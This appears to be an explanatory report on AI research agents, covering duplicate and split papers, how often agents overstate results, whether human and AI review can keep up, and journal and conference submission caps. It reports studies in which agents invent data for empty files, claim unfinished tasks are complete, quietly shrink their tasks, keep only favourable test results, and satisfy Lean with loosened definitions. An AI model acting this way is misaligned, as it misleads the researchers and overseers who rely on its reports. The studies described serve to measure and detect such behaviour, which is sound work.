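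The first test was meant to check whether agents could rediscover findings, and doing so is a sign of skill. But if capable agents tend to reach the same findings from the same question, 20 owners who give their agents that question may get 20 versions of one paper, even if no agent copied anything.

### Splitting one result across several papers

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an AI research agent divides a result into more papers when it gains from each paper. The closest experiment is the Science Utopia simulation by Jin and colleagues, which let each project submit up to two new papers instead of one. The table compares a fixed supply of grants with one that grew with demand.

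| Supply of grants | Change in accepted papers | Original researchers still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with demand | +69% | 49% → 29% |
| Fixed | +63% | 39% → 24% |

A shortage of grants can't fully explain the drop in participation, which occurred even when the number of grants grew with demand. Researchers in the simulation leave when their budget runs out, and resubmitting a rejected paper costs money. Doubling the number of submissions probably led to more rejections and therefore more spending on resubmission. The extra papers also did little to widen the range of topics.

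Another version added researchers in industry, whose employers paid them for accepted papers out of a fixed fund. With the higher limit, the total number of accepted papers rose by 77%, but the share of industry researchers still active after ten years fell from 87% to 56%. A fixed fund pays less per paper when total output rises, so researchers can publish more without being better off.

These effects come from a rule about the number of papers, unlike the repetition in the other experiments. But the simulated researchers submitted existing papers, so a project with two submissions produced two complete papers rather than one paper split in two.

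The output of real systems doesn't settle the question either. The developers of FARS chose the size of its papers themselves. OpenAI sorted its October collection of mathematics papers into groups averaging almost two papers each, but the grouping doesn't show whether one paper per group would have been enough.

The immigration study could easily be adapted into a direct test. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per run and combined the results in one written conclusion. Researchers could give it the same data and let it decide how many papers to write, telling it in half of the runs that it would earn credit for each paper. If those runs produced more papers than the others from a similar set of analyses, the promise of credit would have caused the splitting.

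## Whether agents overstate their results

AI research agents often claim more than their work supports, even when nobody rewards them for the number of papers they write. Much of the evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, in which Lee and colleagues had nine agents each attempt all 15 follow-up papers. An automated judge found that 114 of the 135 submissions failed the honesty check and that none met all three conditions: honesty, completeness and the standard set by the scientist who proposed the follow-up.

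### What counted as a failure

The agents worked under favorable conditions. They had the original paper with its code and data, a detailed description of the follow-up, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. The agents also knew the rules in advance, including that every number in their papers had to match an entry in their experiment logs.

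The table shows why submissions failed the honesty check. Many had more than one problem.

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded results | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Test data used while developing the method | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Wrong results for the existing method used as a comparison | 15 |
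| Results typed into the code but presented as computed | 2 |

The judge compared each paper with the record, so an agent could fail by losing track of its work as well as by lying. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the judge's verdicts and gives some typical examples. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Both are overstatements, but much less serious than inventing an experiment. Typing in a result and presenting it as computed was the clearest form of cheating in the table, and also the rarest.

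A paper can fail the completeness check without overstating anything. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete. Most of the others lacked required files, such as a plan written before the tests or a log for each training run. The complete submission also passed the honesty check, but it did not meet the scientist's standard.

### How much depends on the rule and the judge

Three of the nine agents wrote all 21 papers that passed the honesty check. No papers by the other six (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) passed.

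| Agent | Passed every item | Passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The honesty check had about 18 items per paper, and a paper had to pass every item to pass the check. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each item and its errors were independent, it would pass all 18 only 40% of the time, so this strict rule can make a fairly careful agent look unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 89% of items on average, but only 40% of its papers passed the whole check.

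The rule explains little about the six weakest agents. None of their 90 papers passed even when the threshold fell to 90%, which allows roughly one failed item per paper. On average, these agents passed only 54% to 67% of the items.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was the same model as the most successful agent, which may have biased its verdicts because language models sometimes favor their own work. It graded every submission four times, and a paper passed an item only if at least three of the four verdicts were passes. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether papers had achieved their scientific goal. But the scientists were asked about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether each number matched the logs, so their agreement is not direct evidence that the honesty verdicts were right.

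Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on honesty, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, so favoritism probably doesn't explain why those agents did best. But with another judge, the number of failures could have been well below 114.

### Agents that shrank their own tasks

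To find out how the failures happened, Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent accepted its own work after checking too little of it. In 34, it recognized that it had missed a requirement but did not fix it. In 21, it replaced the required work without permission with something smaller, such as fewer experiments or an easier comparison.

One of Claude Fable 5's submissions shows how an agent can overstate its results without any apparent attempt to deceive. The agent planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but copied the list of experiments from the first program instead of from the plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four of the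 planned ones had never started.

An agent that shrinks its task overstates its results only if it hides the change. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method beat the existing one on one division of the data but did worse on the full dataset and on three other materials. Instead of improving the method, it wrote a paper that described these shortcomings. The paper didn't achieve what the scientist had asked for, but a reader could see that. Someone who counted it as a completed follow-up without reading it would overstate the result, even though the agent hadn't.

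### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a reported number contradicts the logs, the agent may have invented it or confused it with another number. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for each one in the agent's files. Forty-five were not results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right experiment, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and six didn't appear at all.

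Some of the 47 were easy mistakes to make. One agent reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as if it were an average error. Another gave its new method the 0.9992 score of the method it was trying to beat. An agent also reported that its approach multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real but in the wrong place, and estimate the share at 81% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. But when they deliberately made reported numbers wrong by changing the last digits, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, so some of the 47 may be inventions. The strongest evidence for mix-ups is that many of the matches came from closely related experiments,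 which chance would not easily explain.

A program certified a number only if the words around it in the paper fit the words around it in the files. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. An uncertified number is not necessarily wrong, and people could trace most of those they checked. But the program seemed to miss traceable numbers about as often for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in how agents report their work.

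Claude Opus 5.5's share was unexpectedly low, at 14%, although the judge had rated its honesty almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge used only two or three items per paper to check where numbers came from, so the agent may have been careful with its main results and careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would need to check more of its papers to confirm this.

They did not record how many of the wrong numbers made the agent's method look better. If mistakes made it look worse just as often, the papers' results would be unreliable but not systematically inflated.

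### Flaws that readers cannot see

Early AI research agents made some obvious errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two tests from 2025. In Beel and colleagues' independent test of the 2024 AI Scientist, the papers contained invented numerical results and drew conclusions that the experiments didn't support. In MLR-Bench, about 80% of the inspected cases had invented or invalid results.

A paper can also mislead when all its numbers are real. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four hidden flaws in Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They made up a task, sorting strings of colored shapes by a secret rule, that neither system could have seen in training.

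| Possible flaw | What the two systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy test datasets | Favored datasets on which earlier methods had scored well, or took the first few on the list |
| Looking at the test data during training | Did not do this, but sometimes used made-up data or part of the data without saying so in the paper |
| Reporting only flattering measures | Showed no sign of this, though their choices could depend on the order in which the measures were listed |
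| Using test scores to decide which experiments to report | Both did this |

To catch systems that looked at the test data, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the examples. A system that hadn't looked should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would have been suspicious.

The last flaw in the table inflates results even if the system never changes a number. Suppose an agent tests ten versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 72% by luck alone. An agent that reports only this version will appear to have improved the method by two percentage points. Both systems chose what to report using an internal score that rewarded good test results, even when results on the other data were weak.

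Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to identify flawed papers. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Much of the evidence of overstatement is therefore in the logs and code, which readers usually don't see.

A more recent test suggests that agents sometimes know they are selecting favorable results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, which the research organization Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their working records showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the effect of selection the task did not allow.

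### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when the only honest answer is that the task is impossible. Each of its 33 research tasks contained a trap, such as an empty data file or a missing password for a required service. The agent could stop and explain the problem or carry on and produce a report. Seven models attempted every task, making 231 runs.

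Human graders found clear misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Including reports that were poorly done but not dishonest, 34.2% had a problem. The graders found misconduct in one Claude Sonnet 4.6 run and 12 Kimi runs.

In one task, the agent had to analyze readings from industrial machines, but the file contained only column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave average temperatures and vibration levels, named four machines that weren't in the file, and wrote a maintenance schedule for them. All seven models made up data in the tasks where it was missing, though some disclosed this.

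Other failures had less to do with missing information, because the agent noticed a problem but presented it as a discovery. Kimi saw that a flame's speed jumped sharply at a certain pressure, when it should have fallen steadily. It described the jump as evidence for two kinds of combustion and did not consider that a measurement might be wrong.

Yang and colleagues designed every task to tempt agents to cheat, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research. When they removed the wording in the prompt that pressed agents to finish the task, the share of runs in which agents made up data without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still made up data just as often, but they were more likely to admit it.

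Made-up data can be useful for testing a program if everyone knows the data are not real. But the agents still had not done the analysis, and a developer who counted finished reports would credit them with a completed task whether or not they said the data were made up.

### Finished tasks that aren't finished

Counts of completed tasks are especially vulnerable to overstatement if they rely on the agent's own word. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 multi-stage scientific tasks, such as processing data from a chemistry experiment and delivering a set of consistent files. Depending on the model and software, agents completed between 3.1% and 20.6% of the tasks. In Anthropic's Claude Code software, which was tested with models from several developers, agents ended 75.5% of failed runs by saying that the work was complete.

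Suppose an agent completes 20 of the 97 tasks, about the best rate in the test, and reports all 20 as complete. If it also reports 75.5% of its failures as complete, someone counting its reports will credit it with 78 tasks, almost four times the true number.

The agents may have believed these messages. Their average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, so they had usually done most of the work, but a task counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement. An agent can therefore falsely report completion because it checked its work poorly, as with Claude Fable 5's 41 experiments.

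Having a program rather than the agent check whether a proof is valid does not always avoid this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents can satisfy a proof assistant without proving what they were supposed to prove. It cites *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a large group of agents worked on 71 tasks in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. For 34 of the tasks, Lean accepted solutions that relied on a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

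For example, suppose an agent has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could take a shortcut by defining "prime" so loosely that every whole number from 1 upwards qualifies. The proof then takes one line, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another "prime", as in 10 = 1 + 9. Lean accepts the proof because each step follows from the definition. Only someone who reads the definition will notice that the result is worthless.

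The same perspective paper cites another study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted. The rejected proofs used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a statement without proving it. This shortcut is easier to catch than a changed definition, because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, and a changed definition doesn't appear in that list.

### Agents that gave up their best claims

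Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, then read all of the agents' working records and saved code. They found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more attractive conclusion.

The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and a separate budget for computing. Each began with a claim that would have made an attractive paper. One set out to show that training a language model to have a certain trait would also change its behavior in other situations. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim and reported a negative result. The other sought a way to detect when a model's data had changed. It rejected each of its initial ideas as experiments failed, and argued that the approach didn't work.

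Both agents also wrote programs to reproduce every result in their papers. Helper agents reported wrong or invented results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five. In a later run on the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol also honestly reported a negative result. Before the experiment, seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to select favorable results.

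The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Some of their objections were about overstatement, though unusually the overstated claim was a negative one. The second agent had tried a few signals inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap". An agent can report every experiment accurately and still draw a conclusion that is far too strong, whether that conclusion is positive or negative.

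Claude Opus 4.8 behaved well here, although all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the honesty check. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues searched for deception, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any of about 18 kinds of mismatch. Open deception was rare in Lee and colleagues' study too. The agents in the six-day runs also had help, including instructions to check results and repeated criticism from automated reviewers. Two runs with that model are too few to show how often it misreports its work.

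### A count, pressure to finish or lack of skill

None of these tests rewarded agents for each paper, so a reward for output cannot be the immediate cause of the overstatement observed. The training rewards described earlier may have encouraged some of it, but these tests did not vary how the models were trained.

Lack of skill explains part of the overstatement. An agent that loses track of which number came from which experiment will write false papers whatever its motives. Newer models also did better on Lee and colleagues' honesty items. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%, while OpenAI's models improved from 89% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 98% with GPT-6 Astra. These gains support the warning in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation found in one model is weak evidence about later ones.

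Research skill and honest reporting do not always go together. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 met 71% of the scientific and practical requirements, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 75%, but it scored only 67% on the honesty items, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 89%. Developers may have trained the two models differently, or the software that ran them may have made accurate reporting easier for one than the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compared runs by the same agent and found that longer ones were no more honest than shorter ones, so giving an agent more time does not seem to help.

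The evidence for pressure to finish is more direct, because Yang and colleagues varied the pressure and measured the result. The pressure explains why agents hide invented data better than it explains why they invent it. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model that still invents data without the pressure may have learned in training that a finished report is always better than none. Kirgis and colleagues likewise note that their agents could not decline to produce a paper, which may have led one agent to turn a failed project into a claim that the problem had no solution.

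Rewarding the number of papers could make each of these problems worse, because it adds pressure to finish and an owner who wants more papers has less time to check each one. If the owner releases only the papers that report an improvement, careless mistakes could also turn into systematic overstatement. Suppose an agent tests 100 new methods, ten of which are better than the existing ones. It reports these ten correctly but mixes up the numbers for 20 of the others. Half of these mistakes make a method look better than the existing one and half make it look worse. The owner would then release 20 papers, ten of which wrongly report an improvement.

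## Whether checking can keep up with output

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a field or topic, a collection of papers and the software that researchers in the field use. Their prompts contained no scientific ideas, and the agents chose their own problems. The pair told the agents to make original and correct contributions, to have a new agent with no memory of the work review every result, and to continue until someone stopped them.

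Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization and physical science, and proposals for eight programs of laboratory experiments on catalysts. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts, and all the write-ups totaled 1,699 pages. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a full review of the 53 items would take them months. They allowed three working days per item, or about 160 working days for one person, and thought this was probably too low. If the agents worked for four weeks, two people checking full time over the same period could have covered about a quarter of the output.

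They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. How reassuring this is depends on how much they checked and how they chose it. If they had picked five of the 45 papers at random and found nothing wrong, as many as 19 of the 45 could still plausibly contain a major error. If they had picked 20, as many as four could. Both figures assume that they would notice every major error, and neither measures whether the results are new or useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can produce research faster than their owners can review it, but weak evidence that the research is sound.

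It also did not test a reward for volume. One of the prompts ranked importance and usefulness above the number of results, so a large backlog can build up even when nobody asks for quantity. But the same prompt described a publishable result as "a milestone, not a stopping point", which probably kept the number of results growing.

Checking does not always use up the time AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the output, and the rest spent a quarter or less. These scientists mostly used AI for parts of their own work, which are easier to check than a finished paper on a problem somebody else chose.

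### How many errors human referees find

To measure how well referees catch errors, researchers plant some in a manuscript and count how many the referees report. In a 1998 trial by Fiona Godlee and colleagues, 221 referees for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another trial that year, William Baxt and colleagues planted ten major errors. Their 203 referees caught about a third, and 68% did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 522 referees, who found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. Short training courses helped only a little.

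Several referees should catch more errors than one. If each had a 29% chance of catching an error and they worked independently, at least one of three would catch it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one referee to see is often hard for the others too.

Referees also disagree about which papers to accept. The NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and agreement between individual referees is weak too. A review of 48 studies found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At that level, two referees who each accept half of all papers would agree on about 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

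This checking takes a lot of skilled time. A submission usually goes to two or three referees, and a careful review takes several hours. At $50 an hour, three referees who spend five hours each together do $750 worth of work, usually unpaid. That is more than 80 times the $9 that Zhang and colleagues paid to generate a paper.

### Cheaper reviewers that find more errors

AI reviewers have recently found a much larger share of planted errors. The table shows the best single system in each AI test.

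| Reviewers | Subject of the papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 221 human referees (1998) | Medicine | 25% |
| 203 human referees (1998) | Medicine | about 33% |
| 522 human referees (2008) | Medicine | 29% |
| Best AI system (2026) | Psychology | 71% |
| Best AI system (2026) | Astrophysics | 71% |
| Best AI system (2026) | Machine learning | 81% |

The psychology result comes from Litvak, whose best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cost $0.30 per paper. At that price, reviewing all 166 FARS papers would cost about $50. The other two results come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 systems on 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors. A third test, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), covered eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of the errors. The human and AI figures are not directly comparable because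 the papers and errors were different, but the gap is large.

A reviewer that criticized everything would also find most of the errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues had the systems review clean copies of the papers too. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers. An author who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper, so a $0.30 review can still take up a lot of human time.

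The systems did best when they could check something instead of only reading it. In the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors by writing and running short programs. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, retrieves a paper's cited sources. It caught 47% of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Two small open models that other teams had trained for reviewing, one of them on about 79,000 human reviews, found less than 3% of all errors. This fits the argument by You and colleagues that AI reviewers should test claims instead of imitating human reviews, though the two models' small size may also explain their poor results.

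Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. If the errors had been equally hard to find and the systems had worked independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. One deletion removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether they had left out results from other measures.

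Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another study in which nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes. If each judge misses 30% of errors, nine independent judges would all miss a given error about once in 50,000 cases, while two would both miss it in 9% of cases. Mistakes should overlap less if the judges are models from different companies, or a mixture of models, people and programs.

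### Papers with no experiments behind them

AI reviewers have done much worse when a whole paper was invented. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments nobody had run, and three older OpenAI models scored them. The team chose a passing score at which the models would accept about 32% of real ICLR submissions, the conference's own acceptance rate in 2025. In the six sets of fabricated papers, between 32% and 67% passed, so they did at least as well as real ones. At a slightly lower passing score, up to 82% passed. However, the abstract of the paper's 2026 version gives a maximum of 18%, so the highest rate is uncertain.

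The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and gave a passing score anyway. One of the models, o3, did this for 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged for integrity concerns, depending on the set. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional passes may have been real papers. Even so, o3 labeled only 67% of the papers correctly, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

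Newer models would probably do better, but their success at finding planted errors doesn't show how much better. A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper, while an invented study can be consistent throughout. A reviewer may need the logs and code to discover that the experiments never took place. Jiang and colleagues did not test human referees, who also usually see only the paper.

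People can still measure how often AI reviewers fail by checking a random sample of the work they accept. Suppose experts examine 100 of 10,000 accepted claims and find five wrong. The error rate among all 10,000 is then probably between 2% and 11%. Checking a sample takes far less time than checking everything, and Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating it whenever the models change. But the sample does not show which unchecked claims are wrong, so it is more useful for deciding how far to trust a reviewer than whether to trust a particular paper.

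### What a proof assistant guarantees

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. The checking program is small enough for people to inspect, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Human referees can't always establish that a proof is correct. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but couldn't certify it. A team later used proof assistants to verify the result. In quantum information theory, researchers relied on a result from 2010 for 13 years before anyone found a gap in its proof.

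Machine checking can also be quick. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Human review was slower. Later that month, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report or checking whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

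This matters because Lean cannot check whether a statement matches what the author meant to prove. Besides loosening a definition, as in the earlier example about primes, an agent can add a condition that nothing satisfies. The statement "every prime number divisible by 10 is a perfect square" is true only because no prime is divisible by 10, so it gives no information about primes or squares. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements of this kind. In a project on the physics of gases, Lean accepted a result about a class of functions, but a human reader noticed that the result was trivial because the class contained only the function that is always zero.

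Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the paper. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, because the statement is far shorter. Another AI agent could make the comparison, but it might misread the statement in the same way as the agent that wrote it. Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet made this comparison for the Lean proofs in their own collection.

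Programs that agents write to check their own work deserve less trust than Lean. One group of agents in the swarm experiment built a program to confirm lower limits on the answers to optimization problems, and reported confirmed limits for 269 of 289 problems. Another agent then found that the program accepted some invalid steps. The repaired program accepted only 188 of the original results, and a new run raised the total to 203. None of the rejected limits turned out to be false, but the agents had not justified them properly. Before the other agent found the flaw, anyone counting confirmed results would have overstated the total by about a third.

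### When a check needs an experiment

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Researchers can test an algorithm by running it, and they can repeat an economic analysis if they have the data and code. Repeating the analysis confirms that the numbers are correct, but not that the data answer the question. Often researchers can't even repeat the analysis. Victoria Stodden and colleagues (2018) requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and were able to reproduce the findings of only 26%.

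A cheap check can also be a poor one. You and colleagues capture this by dividing the cost of a check by how decisive its evidence is:

effective cost = c / κ

Here c is the cost of a check, and κ runs from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means that the check settles the question. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to check a proof, with a κ of 1, and two hours to repeat a computer simulation of a new battery. If the simulation leaves out much of the relevant chemistry, repeating it might have a κ of only 0.01. The effective cost, c/κ, is then 100 hours for the proof and 200 for the simulation.

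Experiments are the decisive check on many claims about the physical world. Nobody has yet carried out any of the eight catalyst programs that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed. An agent could write 1,000 such proposals in the time it takes a laboratory to test a few. If the laboratory can test 20 a week, it will need almost a year to test them all. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years to repeat, however many agents are available.

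Robots can speed up some experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as its starting mixture. But someone still has to interpret the measurements correctly. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that other scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly.

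Few AI research agents use outside measurements to check their work as they go. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that could run the research cycle by themselves. Only one had an independently validated check of this kind, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates agents based on language models. The survey concentrated on computer science, so its count is weak evidence of how many such systems exist in laboratories. But a system's ability to complete a research cycle does not guarantee that anything outside the system has tested the result.

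### Duplicates that pass every check

Even a perfect check of each paper on its own would miss duplication, because finished papers, like research ideas, have to be compared with one another to detect it. If two agents correctly analyze the same data and write almost identical papers, both should pass. So should three papers that each correctly report part of one study.

Suppose 1,000 reviewers each receive ten of 10,000 new papers, which include 1,000 pairs of duplicates. If the organizers assign papers at random, only about one pair will go to the same reviewer. The other duplicates could all pass, even if every reviewer works perfectly. Assigning papers by topic would send more pairs to the same reviewer, but most pairs on a popular topic would still go to different reviewers.

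In a small example from the swarm experiment, one of the optimization drafts restates results from two others in the same collection. Gusev and Bernal Neira say so in their list of papers, but a referee who received only that draft might not know.

Ten thousand papers form about 50 million pairs, which is far too many for people to compare, but software can measure how similar the texts are. Someone then has to decide whether similar papers make the same contribution. If the software flagged one pair in 10,000, there would be about 5,000 pairs to judge, which would take 1,250 hours at 15 minutes each.

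The software also has to recognize the same result in different words. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a search tool found every exact copy of an earlier claim and nearly every paraphrase, but only about three-quarters of the claims whose content was spread across several earlier papers. Splitting results across papers could therefore make later duplicates harder to detect.

No tool can find a match in a paper it can't read. Another tool missed an earlier source because the source was not in the collections it searched. Papers behind paywalls and manuscripts under confidential review can cause the same problem. If an owner sends two versions of a study to different journals in the same week, neither journal can normally see the other's version until one of them publishes its version.

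## What could be counted or limited instead

When papers arrive faster than people can check them, conferences and funders can limit how many each person submits. Developers can stop rewarding agents for the number of outputs. All three can require records that make the work easier to check.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv complained of more "thin papers of narrow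 scope" and more salami papers, and that a fairly small share of authors took up much of the volunteer moderators' time.

The limit discourages splitting only among people who would otherwise exceed it. In the earlier example where writing took almost no effort, a full paper yielded 3.9 and each of four slices yielded 2.4. An owner with many finished studies and only two slots a month gains more by filling them with full papers. But an owner with one study a year can still submit four slices, because the limit allows 24 papers a year.

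The first result was not encouraging, as arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One month's total can't show how many papers would have arrived without the limit, or whether fewer of those submitted were weak. A limit per person also doesn't limit the total, since about 20,000 people submitting two papers each could match September's figure.

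Co-authors can also take turns submitting, because arXiv counts only the person who submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi (2026) notes that a paper mill could too. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, which makes it harder to invent submitters but doesn't stop real co-authors from taking turns.

Avasthi's main objection is that the rule penalizes people who did nothing wrong. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back or have a co-author submit it, and a rejected paper still counts toward the limit. Waiting a month is a minor inconvenience for that laboratory, but a bigger problem for someone who wants to share many negative results or small datasets quickly. Those are among the outputs that supporters of volume most want recorded.

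### A talk for every paper

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and describes the new rules as experiments. Submissions carry their authors' names and are open to the public. Each needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

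The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list showed 1,665. Submissions doubled despite the limit, though there might have been even more without it. The list included papers whose videos were not yet due, so some may have dropped out later.

The video may do more than the limit because it restores some of the effort that AI removed from writing. If a talk takes ten hours to prepare, five papers require 50 hours of human work, even if an agent wrote them quickly. Watching all 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them. An author could still rehearse a script written by AI, since nobody asks questions during a recording. The video also does little to prevent fragmentation, because someone who understands a study can give a good talk on each of three papers made from it.

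The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) allows 25 papers per author. Its *2027 Author Guidelines* also tie submissions to the supply of reviewers by letting each person appear on only one paper that has no author with the publication record needed to review. This makes it harder for newcomers to flood the conference, but it also gives them a reason to list a qualified researcher as a co-author even if that person contributed nothing.

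Funders face the same problem with grant applications. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, could submit at most six applications a year. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round, although few people averaged more than six a year. If each application had a 15% chance of success, submitting six would give a 62% chance of at least one grant, and submitting 40 would make a grant almost certain. A laboratory could get around the limit by naming different people as principal investigators.

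| Where | Limit | Who uses up an allowance |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers a month | The person who submits |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Every author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers | Every author |
| NIH | 6 applications a year | Every principal investigator |

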